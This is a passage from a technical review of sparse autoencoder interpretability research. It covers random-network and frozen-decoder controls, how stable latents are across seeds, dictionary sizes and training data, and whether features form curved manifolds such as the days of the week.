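If an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing also scores well, a high score can't show that an SAE has found something the network learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of every weight matrix in their one-layer model and training a new SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Its latents had a higher median readability score than those from the real model.

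Most of these high scores came from latents that fire on a single token, which are easy to describe. Among the other latents, those from the real model scored higher than those from the shuffled model, which scored about as well as ordinary neurons. Human raters also favored the real model. In a test of the latents' effects, a language model read a latent's description and had to predict which output tokens the latent makes more likely. Its median accuracy was 74% for the real model and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled one.

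Heap and colleagues ran a much larger version of this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (They cite Bricken and colleagues as having found that readability scores do separate real from random models, but the medians in that paper's appendix point the other way.) They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals
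- the same, but with the original vectors for input and output tokens
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every input token's vector, so that even two occurrences of the same word have nothing in common

The study scored 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise version scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored worse than the trained one. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

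One measure did separate them: entropy, which is zero if a latent fires on only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more tokens. The table gives averages for the latents that Heap and colleagues show in detail from Pythia-6.9B, two for each layer they studied:

| | Trained | Random weights, original token vectors | Noise input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing score, layers 0 to 16 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
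| Entropy, layer 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Entropy, layer 16 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

The samples are tiny, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.83 may be due to chance. But the entropies follow the pattern in the full results, where latents in the trained network become less tied to single tokens in later layers, while those in the random networks don't.

One latent in layer 16 of the random network fires on the word "record" and has a readability score of 0.97 and an entropy of 0.001. A latent in the same layer of the trained network has a score of 0.96 but an entropy of 0.41. It fires on many different numbers, and most of its top examples are house numbers in European addresses. Only the trained network had latents that combined high entropy with a high readability score. High entropy alone is not a sign of quality, since the noise version has the highest entropy.

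A random network's activations can still contain factors from its input, however. Suppose the input vectors are sparse sums of the form z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …. Multiplying them by a random matrix W gives z₁Wa₁ + z₂Wa₂ + …, which has the same strengths but new directions. An SAE trained on the result could correctly recover factors that were already in the input, such as which word is present. The "record" latent may match such a factor, even though the network never learned to use it.

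Heap and colleagues also considered a less favorable explanation, that random networks create sparse structure of their own. In small experiments, random two-layer networks turned even pure noise into vectors that SAEs could describe relatively sparsely. Heap and colleagues could not tell which explanation matters more in language models. Under either explanation, a high average readability score does not show that an SAE has found the results of learned computation.

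Some scores avoid this weakness. Heap and colleagues note that in the 2024 work on chess, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, are not already sparse in the input the way words are.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. They built three controls:

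- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

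The SAEs were trained on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens for each. The next table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160. Sparse probing tests whether a simple classifier can detect a concept, such as a person's profession, from the values of one or a few latents. RAVEL tests whether one fact can be edited without changing others.

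| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Readability was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 or 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (the paper gives both figures). These scores come from 200 latents and a single training run of each SAE.

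The paper's abstract compares the trained SAE with its controls on readability (0.90 against 0.87), probing (0.72 against 0.69) and editing (0.72 against 0.73). But no single control achieved all three results. The control score for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did much worse than the trained SAE on explained variance and RAVEL. The frozen decoder's directions weren't fully random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution fitted to real activation vectors.

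The trained SAEs also beat the controls on many tests. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each measure, covering both layers of Gemma, the layer of Llama, two SAE designs and several versions of the controls. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for RAVEL. The remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences, because each SAE had only three training runs.

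We can learn little about the SAEs from some of the close RAVEL results. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.50, and the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 on Llama, so a control could hardly score much lower. Layer 12 of Gemma is a better test, and there only the soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one.

The frozen encoder is the strictest control for readability because its latents fire in largely random patterns. Only about 30% of them scored above 0.7. Readability scores can therefore distinguish trained latents from mostly random ones, but not full training from soft-frozen training. How serious that limitation is depends largely on how random a soft-frozen SAE is.

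### How much a soft-frozen SAE can learn

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen control because SAEs seemed to gain most of their reconstruction quality without moving far from where they started. After 5% of training, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting values. The researchers attributed the control's success to "vanishingly small adjustments" of nearly random directions.

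But a latent's direction can turn 37 degrees from its random start and still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it. At this limit, the direction is 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random start and u can be any direction perpendicular to r. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random start is almost perpendicular to any given true direction, but training could still bring the latent to a similarity of about 0.6 with that true direction. The closest of the SAE's 73,728 starting directions could reach almost 0.7.

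Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can exactly reach a given true direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out exact recovery but not partial recovery, which may be enough for a high score. The limit also applies only to the decoder. The encoder can learn freely, so some latents may fire on the right inputs even though their directions are wrong, like the potato latent in the earlier example.

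Results with tighter limits suggest that the learned part accounts for much of the SAE's performance. With completely frozen random directions, the SAE had an explained variance of 0.43 and a RAVEL score of 0.56. These rose to 0.69 and 0.68 with a limit of 0.95, which lets the learned part u have a weight of up to 0.31, and to 0.79 and 0.73 with a limit of 0.8. Scores for probing with one latent did not rise from the 0.67 measured with frozen directions, staying between 0.64 and 0.66 with the three limits that Korznikov and colleagues tried, so this kind of probing seems to be a poor test of whether the decoder has learned anything.

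### What follows when a control matches

A score is evidence of recovery only if it is more likely when the SAE has found the true factors than when it hasn't. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that an SAE has found them, and that it would reach a readability of 0.9 equally often whether or not it had. After seeing a score of 0.9, we should still think the chance is 50%. So if a random control scores as high as the trained SAE, the trained SAE's score no longer supports recovery, but the match isn't evidence that the trained SAE failed.

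To show that readability tests give meaningless latents high scores, a control must not have found real factors itself. A random network may contain real factors from its input, and a soft-frozen SAE may have partly learned the model's factors. Their high scores could therefore come from meaningless latents, or from latents that match something real but not enough to support what researchers want to claim. In either case, a high readability score doesn't show that a latent matches a factor the model computes with.

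Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the frozen-part experiments. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that researchers train all three controls alongside any new SAE design and report the gap on each measure separately. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) applies a similar rule to agreement between training runs, comparing every score with what random dictionaries would get.

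## What changes between seeds, sizes and datasets

Someone who trains an SAE chooses a seed (a number that sets the random starting weights), the number of latents and the training text. These choices don't change the language model. If latents correspond to factors the model already has, the same latents should reappear when the choices change, as long as the SAE has enough latents to represent those factors and the training text includes examples of them.

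### How researchers match latents

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Most researchers look for counterparts by comparing decoder directions. Others run both SAEs on the same text and correlate the latents' values. They also need a rule for pairing latents. A nearest-match rule pairs each latent in the first SAE with the most similar one in the second, so several latents can share a match. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once and maximizes the total similarity.

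Suppose latents A1 and A2 in the first SAE have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with latent B1 in the second, and of 0.2 and 0.6 with latent B2. If each latent is matched to its nearest neighbor, both match B1 above the usual threshold of 0.7, so the agreement is 100%. Under one-to-one matching, A1 is paired with B1 and A2 with B2. Only the first pair exceeds 0.7, so the agreement falls to 50%. With a threshold of 0.5, both pairs would pass and the agreement would be 100% again.

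In real dictionaries, the two rules usually give similar results, and the threshold and strictness of the criterion affect the results more than the choice of rule does. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures: the average similarity of nearest matches, the share of latents with a match above 0.7, and a stricter share that also requires the encoders to match.

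A cosine similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is far above chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps the angles between its latents but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no pair of latents across the two dictionaries reached 0.7. In the unrotated dictionaries, matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

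A pair of latents below the threshold may still be related, because two latents that each have a similarity of 0.8 with the same true direction can have a similarity as low as 0.28 with each other.

### Different seeds

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same activations in the same order, with only the seed changed. It counts a latent as shared if one-to-one matching gives it the same partner in another SAE by both encoder and decoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on each. Only 42% of latents were shared in SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, and 30% in SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B.

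The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly with more runs. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Some latents without a counterpart were easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. Its similarity to its assigned partner in the second SAE was only 0.10.

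These results have at least two possible explanations. The model may have more factors than an SAE can hold, so each run finds a different subset of them. Or there may be several equally good ways to divide the same activations, in which case individual latents have no special status.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for evidence of the second explanation. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. Roughly half of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

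Individual unstable latents mattered little. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for this difference by removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. A typical unstable latent fired on words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one fired on phrases such as "so as to".

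As a group, however, the unstable latents were more reproducible. Their decoder directions varied mostly within a limited subspace, and the subspace from one run closely approximated the subspace from another. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data with 100 factors in 32 dimensions to show how this could happen. They gave 80 factors unrelated directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the latents they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe every point in it, so different runs can cover the same plane with different directions.

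The evidence for this explanation is weaker in GPT-2 than in the artificial example. The subspace of the unstable latents had an effective size of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, far larger than a plane. SAEs trained on the same activations might share a subspace that large because the activations vary most in those directions. Gerasimov and colleagues say that basis ambiguity may not explain every unstable latent. Results for whole dictionaries are also mixed in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). On a scale where identical SAEs score 1, two SAEs with different seeds averaged only 0.376 on Pythia-70M, while a pair for a one-layer model of children's stories scored 0.94.

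In one control, agreement between seeds distinguished a trained model from a random one better than readability did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still had high readability scores, but the share that were stable across seeds fell sharply.

### More training data

With longer training, more of an SAE's latents reappear in other runs. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia-70M, 15% of latents were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. These figures leave out latents that matched in only one of two other runs. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

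Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. By 25 to 50 million, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference, and the scores for finding a concept with one latent were about as good even at 5 million. Scores for readability, editing and removing knowledge went up in some settings and down in others. The latents themselves kept changing. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 2B, using the same strict criterion as Paulo and Belrose:

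| Activation vectors | BatchTopK: same partner by encoder and decoder | BatchTopK: also above 0.7 | ReLU: same partner by encoder and decoder | ReLU: also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

An SAE can do well on the usual benchmarks long before its latents become stable. Figures calculated without a threshold are much less meaningful. In one pair matched without a threshold, the latent from the small-data SAE fired on medical topics, while the latent matched to it fired on mathematical expressions and code.

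Even the strict figures may be too high. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show have the same position in both dictionaries. For instance, latent 1507 in one is paired with latent 1507 in the other. With at least 16,384 latents, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights, so some of the similarity may be left over from those weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data learn the same latents if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the loss has only one best dictionary and that training finds it. The earlier theorems and experiments suggest that neither is safe to assume for a language model.

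### Larger and smaller dictionaries

The extra latents in a larger SAE may represent new information or describe the same information in finer detail. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, distinguished the two cases with a method called stitching. They added single latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A latent was novel if the error fell, and duplicated information already in the smaller SAE if the error rose. They used the duplicating latents to replace the most similar latents in the smaller SAE.

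"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Some latents in a larger SAE are novel, meaning that adding them to a smaller SAE reduces its reconstruction error. These mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE. The threshold varies between models, and was about 0.4 for two public SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that fell below 0.7 when compared with the 768-latent SAE. One of them fired on "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 22% higher on text where this latent fired than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

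So the smaller dictionary had missed some things, which fits the view that larger SAEs find more of the true factors. But the larger SAE had 1,536 latents to the smaller one's 768, and only 657 of them were novel. At least 111 of the 768 additional latents were therefore variants of old ones. Some resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

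To find out whether latents are made of simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and described each direction with about four of them. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

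The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variation in the decoder directions. Four well-chosen directions out of 2,304 random ones would explain only about 6%, so the latents clearly share components. Leask and colleagues concluded that latents in large SAEs are often not atomic. That seems right for the latents, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a separate factor for Einstein. The meta-SAE had only one latent for every 21 directions, which left little room for one specific to Einstein, and such a factor could lie in the unexplained 45%. An Einstein latent would also split into shared components if it had absorbed the direction for "scientist".

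The results may also depend on sparsity. While the dictionary grew 128-fold, the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. If the model has many more active factors than that, sparsity forces the SAE to combine them, no matter how many latents it has.

### Tests of the recovery principle

The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues predicts that larger dictionaries keep the most common factors and add rarer ones. They tested it on two embedding models, Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron, which turn a whole text into one vector. Their SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents.

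About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Matching latents by activations instead of directions gave shares of 60% (Gemini) and 66% (Nemotron). The persistent latents also tended to be more common, as the principle predicts. Among SAEs with 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time.

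This is strong evidence that the small dictionaries are not arbitrary summaries. The evidence is weaker for the large ones, because the roughly 3,000 persistent Gemini directions make up just 2.3% of the dictionary with 131,072 latents.

For the second test, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match in the SAE trained on another collection. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, typically matched about 1% of the time and at most 15%. The SAE directions therefore depended less on the dataset than principal components did. However, one of the five collections contained the other four, and only two of the ten pairs were certain to share no data. The upper end of the 26–59% range may come from pairs that overlapped.

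The third test concerned parent concepts that disappear as a dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues explain this with three factors, the parent "pet" and its children "dog" and "cat".

- If an SAE has one latent for the family, it learns a mixture that fires on all pets.
- If it has two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on pets in general.
- If it has three, it can learn each factor separately, and the general latent returns.

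In Gemini SAEs of increasing size, a single latent's coverage of words starting with "a" fell and then rose. With 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the most general latent fired on every "ah" word but only 24–39% of the words in each of the other three groups. With 131,072 latents, one latent fired on at least 93% of the words in every group. Across word beginnings, places and biological species, average recovery was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents for both broad and narrow categories.

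But the SAEs also differed in how many latents could be active: 32 in those with up to 4,096 latents, 64 in the middle sizes and 128 in the two largest. When Peng and colleagues raised this limit for the smaller SAEs to match the largest, the dip disappeared. The lost parents may have returned mainly because more latents could be active, rather than because the dictionary was larger. This suggests that researchers can avoid some splitting, and so improve recovery, by choosing a higher L0.

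### Why the results differ

The contrast between "70% persist" and "30% are shared" is smaller than it looks, because the two figures come from dictionaries of very different sizes. Peng and colleagues also retrained some of their SAEs with new seeds, which allows a more direct comparison:

| Study | Model | Latents | Matching rule | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
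| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding | 32,768 | Decoder | 54% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder, in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding | 4,096 | Decoder | 87% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Several sizes | Decoder | 94% |

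Dictionary size explains much of the difference. In Peng and colleagues' own SAEs, agreement between seeds fell from 92% with 512 latents to 54% with 32,768. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend on Pythia-160M. A natural explanation, based on the recovery principle, is that a larger dictionary has more latents for rare factors, many of which are about equally useful for reducing the error.

The number of active latents also affects stability. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. A possible reason is that, by the rough rule from compressed sensing, stable codes for 8,192 latents would need about 310, 530 and 890 dimensions respectively, and the layer has 512. With 256 active latents, an SAE could therefore describe the same vector in many different ways. But the rule can't explain all the variation between seeds,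 since Peng and colleagues' SAE with 32,768 latents was well within the limit and still changed a lot. Most of the latents in Lim and colleagues' SAEs also hardly ever fired when 256 were active at a time.

Leask and colleagues' 94% is probably due partly to their training method. They used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that these agree more between seeds than TopK SAEs do, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues.

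The kind of activation vector may also matter. An embedding model's vector covers a whole text, so it is less likely to represent the word fragments that made up many of the unstable latents in GPT-2. Frequency also seems to matter less in language-model layers. In Pythia-70M, a stable latent was more common than an unstable one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the inner layers of language models next. Until someone repeats their full set of experiments there, the evidence for the recovery principle comes mostly from embedding models.

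### What agreement can prove

A latent that reappears in many runs is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but it may still fail to match a true factor, because separate runs can make the same mistake, such as absorption. With an L1 penalty, the absorbed pair of latents has the lowest loss, so SAEs with different seeds should tend to learn a parent latent that misses the same inputs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable in an SAE with an L1 penalty, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with a similar L0. However, the L1 SAE explained less of the variance in the activations (83% versus 89%).

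Choosing L0 by agreement would be risky for the same reason. The stable share of Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs rose from 50% with 80 active latents to 62% with 32. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed on artificial data that latents become mixtures of factors when L0 is too low. A researcher who chose L0 only by agreement could therefore end up with reproducible mixtures.

Lim and colleagues' main finding may be a sign of this. The best single predictor of a latent's stability was crowding, the average similarity of its decoder direction to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded latents were more stable, although the researchers had expected isolated ones to be the most reproducible. They suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run has to represent. But according to Peng and colleagues, latents often crowd together because each has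 mixed in the same parent factor. If so, some of the most stable latents in Pythia-70M are mixtures.

Agreement can also come from how researchers set up the runs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind researchers that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similar latents in different layers may partly reflect that shared seed. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) say that the archetypal SAE's reported stability came from giving every run the same starting clusters. Their own method requires each latent's encoder and decoder to have an inner product of 1. It raises agreement between seeds and improves reconstruction, but neither result shows that the latents are closer to the true factors.

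Even agreement between different models has more than one explanation. Peng and colleagues compared the activations of their largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs and found about 11,000 matching latents, or 8% of each dictionary, including latents for trade tariffs and mechanical bearings. These latents are not quirks of one SAE or model, but they could reflect categories in the text that both models received. In that case, they would be causes in the world, but not necessarily variables that either model uses.

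Low agreement is also ambiguous. Two SAEs may differ because their features don't match the true factors, but they would also differ if each had learned a different subset of those factors or if they represented the same subspace with different directions.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should nevertheless make consistency between runs a standard test for SAEs. Without consistency, other groups cannot replicate findings about particular latents, and researchers have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch. Song and colleagues propose a score that pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on language-model activations, which they take as evidence that high consistency is achievable.

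Very different sets of similarities can have the same average, though. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, or that 60% of pairs are identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.50. With a threshold of 0.7, the first case would count as 100% agreement and the second as 60%.

Song and colleagues also found that consistency between runs tracked recovery of the true factors in artificial data with 16 factors in 8 dimensions. TopK SAEs recovered the factors with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. But these SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were factors, and the TopK SAEs also had the right L0. On real models, where nobody knows either number, standard SAEs are more consistent than TopK SAEs.

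Consistency is a useful minimum requirement for claims about individual latents, but a poor target on its own, because a method that always returned the same random directions would get a perfect score. Measuring reconstruction as well can reduce this risk. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. But the extra training made some of its latents less reproducible again, which suggests that optimizing for reconstruction itself pushes some latents toward directions that don't appear in other runs.

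## Other candidate units: neurons, subspaces and curved sets

An SAE describes every factor with one direction and one strength. If some of a model's factors have a different form, no single latent can match them, however well the SAE is trained. The unstable GPT-2 latents that shared a subspace across seeds may reflect such factors. Researchers have proposed three other kinds of unit: sets that span several dimensions, the model's own neurons, and pieces of its weights.

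### Factors with more than one dimension

Days of the week are the standard example of a curved set. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days as points on a circle, in calendar order. Months form a circle too, and so do the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

A circle takes up two dimensions, but so would two separate factors. Engels and colleagues therefore call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if someone can turn and shift its axes so that it splits in one of two ways:

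- The two parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of a place might be.
- The parts never occur together, and at least one has fewer dimensions than the whole. This would be true if each breed of dog had its own direction.

A continuous circle does not split in either way. On a circle of radius 1, a point whose first coordinate is 1 must have a second coordinate of 0, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't change this. A straight line also contains at most two of the circle's points.

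Engels and colleagues also intervened on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the results suggest that both models compute with them when solving problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. Each circle lies in a plane, so linear methods can still read it, but the narrower assumption that every factor has a single direction fails.

### How an SAE divides a circle

Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. Midnight is at (1, 0), 6:00 at (0, 1), noon at (−1, 0) and 18:00 at (0, −1), and all times are equally common. A TopK SAE that may use only one latent per input does best if it spaces its decoder directions evenly. The latent closest to the activation vector fires, and the reconstruction improves as the SAE gets more latents:

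| Latents | Time covered by each | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 hours | 82% |
| 8 | 3 hours | 95% |
| 24 | 1 hour | 99.4% |

This model has only one factor, the time, but 24 latents could divide it into hours. One might fire from 2:30 to 3:30 and the next from 3:30 to 4:30. Each would be easy to describe and would have perfect specificity and sensitivity for its hour, even though the borders between latents are arbitrary. Turning all 24 directions by 5 degrees would move every border by 20 minutes without changing the error, so another seed could easily produce 24 different latents.

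The uniqueness theorems do not apply here. Reconstruction with one active latent is not exact. Two active latents can make it exact, but any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the spark condition.

Steering by adding just one of these latents can fail to produce the time we want. If we start at midnight, (1, 0), and add one unit of the 6:00 direction, we get (1, 1), which points to 3:00 and is 41% too long. If we add one unit of the noon direction instead, we get (0, 0), which doesn't represent any time. To change midnight to 6:00, we have to remove the midnight latent and add the 6:00 latent.

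An SAE that can use two latents at once needs only four to rebuild the circle exactly, one for each half of each axis. The 6:00 latent would fire from midnight to noon and peak at 6:00. People might find this latent harder to describe than one for a single hour, but the four would span the right plane, and the only redundancy would be the extra latents needed because latents can't take negative values.

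In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and saw similar tiling with 4, 8 and 24 latents. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until the circle had dozens.

One concern is that tiling uses up latents that could have represented rarer factors. In the clock example, a ninth latent lowers the average squared error on inputs that contain a time by 0.010. If 10% of inputs contain a time, it lowers the error over all inputs by about 0.001. That is a larger reduction than the SAE would get from a latent for a separate factor that has strength 1 and appears on fewer than one input in a thousand.

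How serious this is depends on how quickly the gains from adding latents shrink. On a circle, the error falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of latents, so a growing dictionary would use a shrinking share of its latents on it. If the error falls much more slowly, one common factor can take up nearly all the latents. In a simulation of that case by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million factors.

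Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real SAEs behave like this. When they also let the points' distance from the centre vary, their SAEs did not tile the set, and the loss levelled off early. Real factors usually vary in strength, so this result makes the worst case less likely.

### Curved sets in language models

Researchers call curved sets such as circles manifolds. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

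- Capture: a small group of latents spans the set's subspace, and the same group represents every point.
- Shattering: each latent covers its own part of the set, and the latents rarely fire together.
- Dilution: many latents cover overlapping parts, and no small group is enough.

On artificial data with 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, TopK SAEs came closest to capture with about four active latents. When fewer latents were active, unrelated groups of latents shared each manifold. More active latents led to dilution.

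Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as temperature, colour and year. The SAEs showed dilution, in that they needed far more latents to reconstruct a concept than the number of dimensions it occupied. This happened even though every SAE in the analysis explained more than 85% of the variance overall.

Some of the latents for years fired on years with a particular last digit, while others tracked the decade. These latents may not be mistakes, since a model could well compute with the digit and the decade separately. Two sets of latents would then describe the model better than one smooth curve of years.

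If one latent covers only part of a factor, researchers can try to interpret groups of latents instead, which requires finding the right groups. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping latents with similar decoder directions. But latents on opposite sides of a circle have very different directions. In a ring of seven evenly spaced days, the cosine similarity is 0.62 between neighbouring days and −0.90 between days three apart.

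Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping latents using statistics on which ones fire together or exclude each other. This method recovered known groups for temperature and colour and found a new one for measurement error in scientific text. They still regard grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the boundaries between groups. Moving from directions to manifolds therefore leaves the problem of deciding which latents belong together.

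A ring of points also doesn't show that the model uses the space between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for days of the week, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a smooth ring through the average activation vectors of the seven days at layer 2, then moved the model's activation along it in equal steps. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between. At layer 28 the output changed more smoothly, but layers so close to the output may represent the model's next prediction rather than the day.

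Gupta and colleagues also looked for text whose vector lies between those of two days. Engels and colleagues had reported that early times shift a day's vector towards the previous day and late times towards the next. Gupta and colleagues saw the same pattern, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, while equally large changes outside the plane of the ring moved the prediction by one or two hours. Weekdays in ordinary web text also formed seven clusters instead of filling the ring.

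If this is right, each latent in an SAE with one latent per day corresponds to a separate state of the model, so the SAE isn't dividing the circle arbitrarily. Under the strict definition of Engels and colleagues, seven exact points would count as reducible, since a line can pass through two of them and miss the rest. But the calendar order of the points could still matter for arithmetic with days, and describing each point separately would leave out that order. The weekday result may also not extend to concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature.

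A single direction may not have a single meaning either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that makes a language model do a different task at each of four strengths. Two other vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

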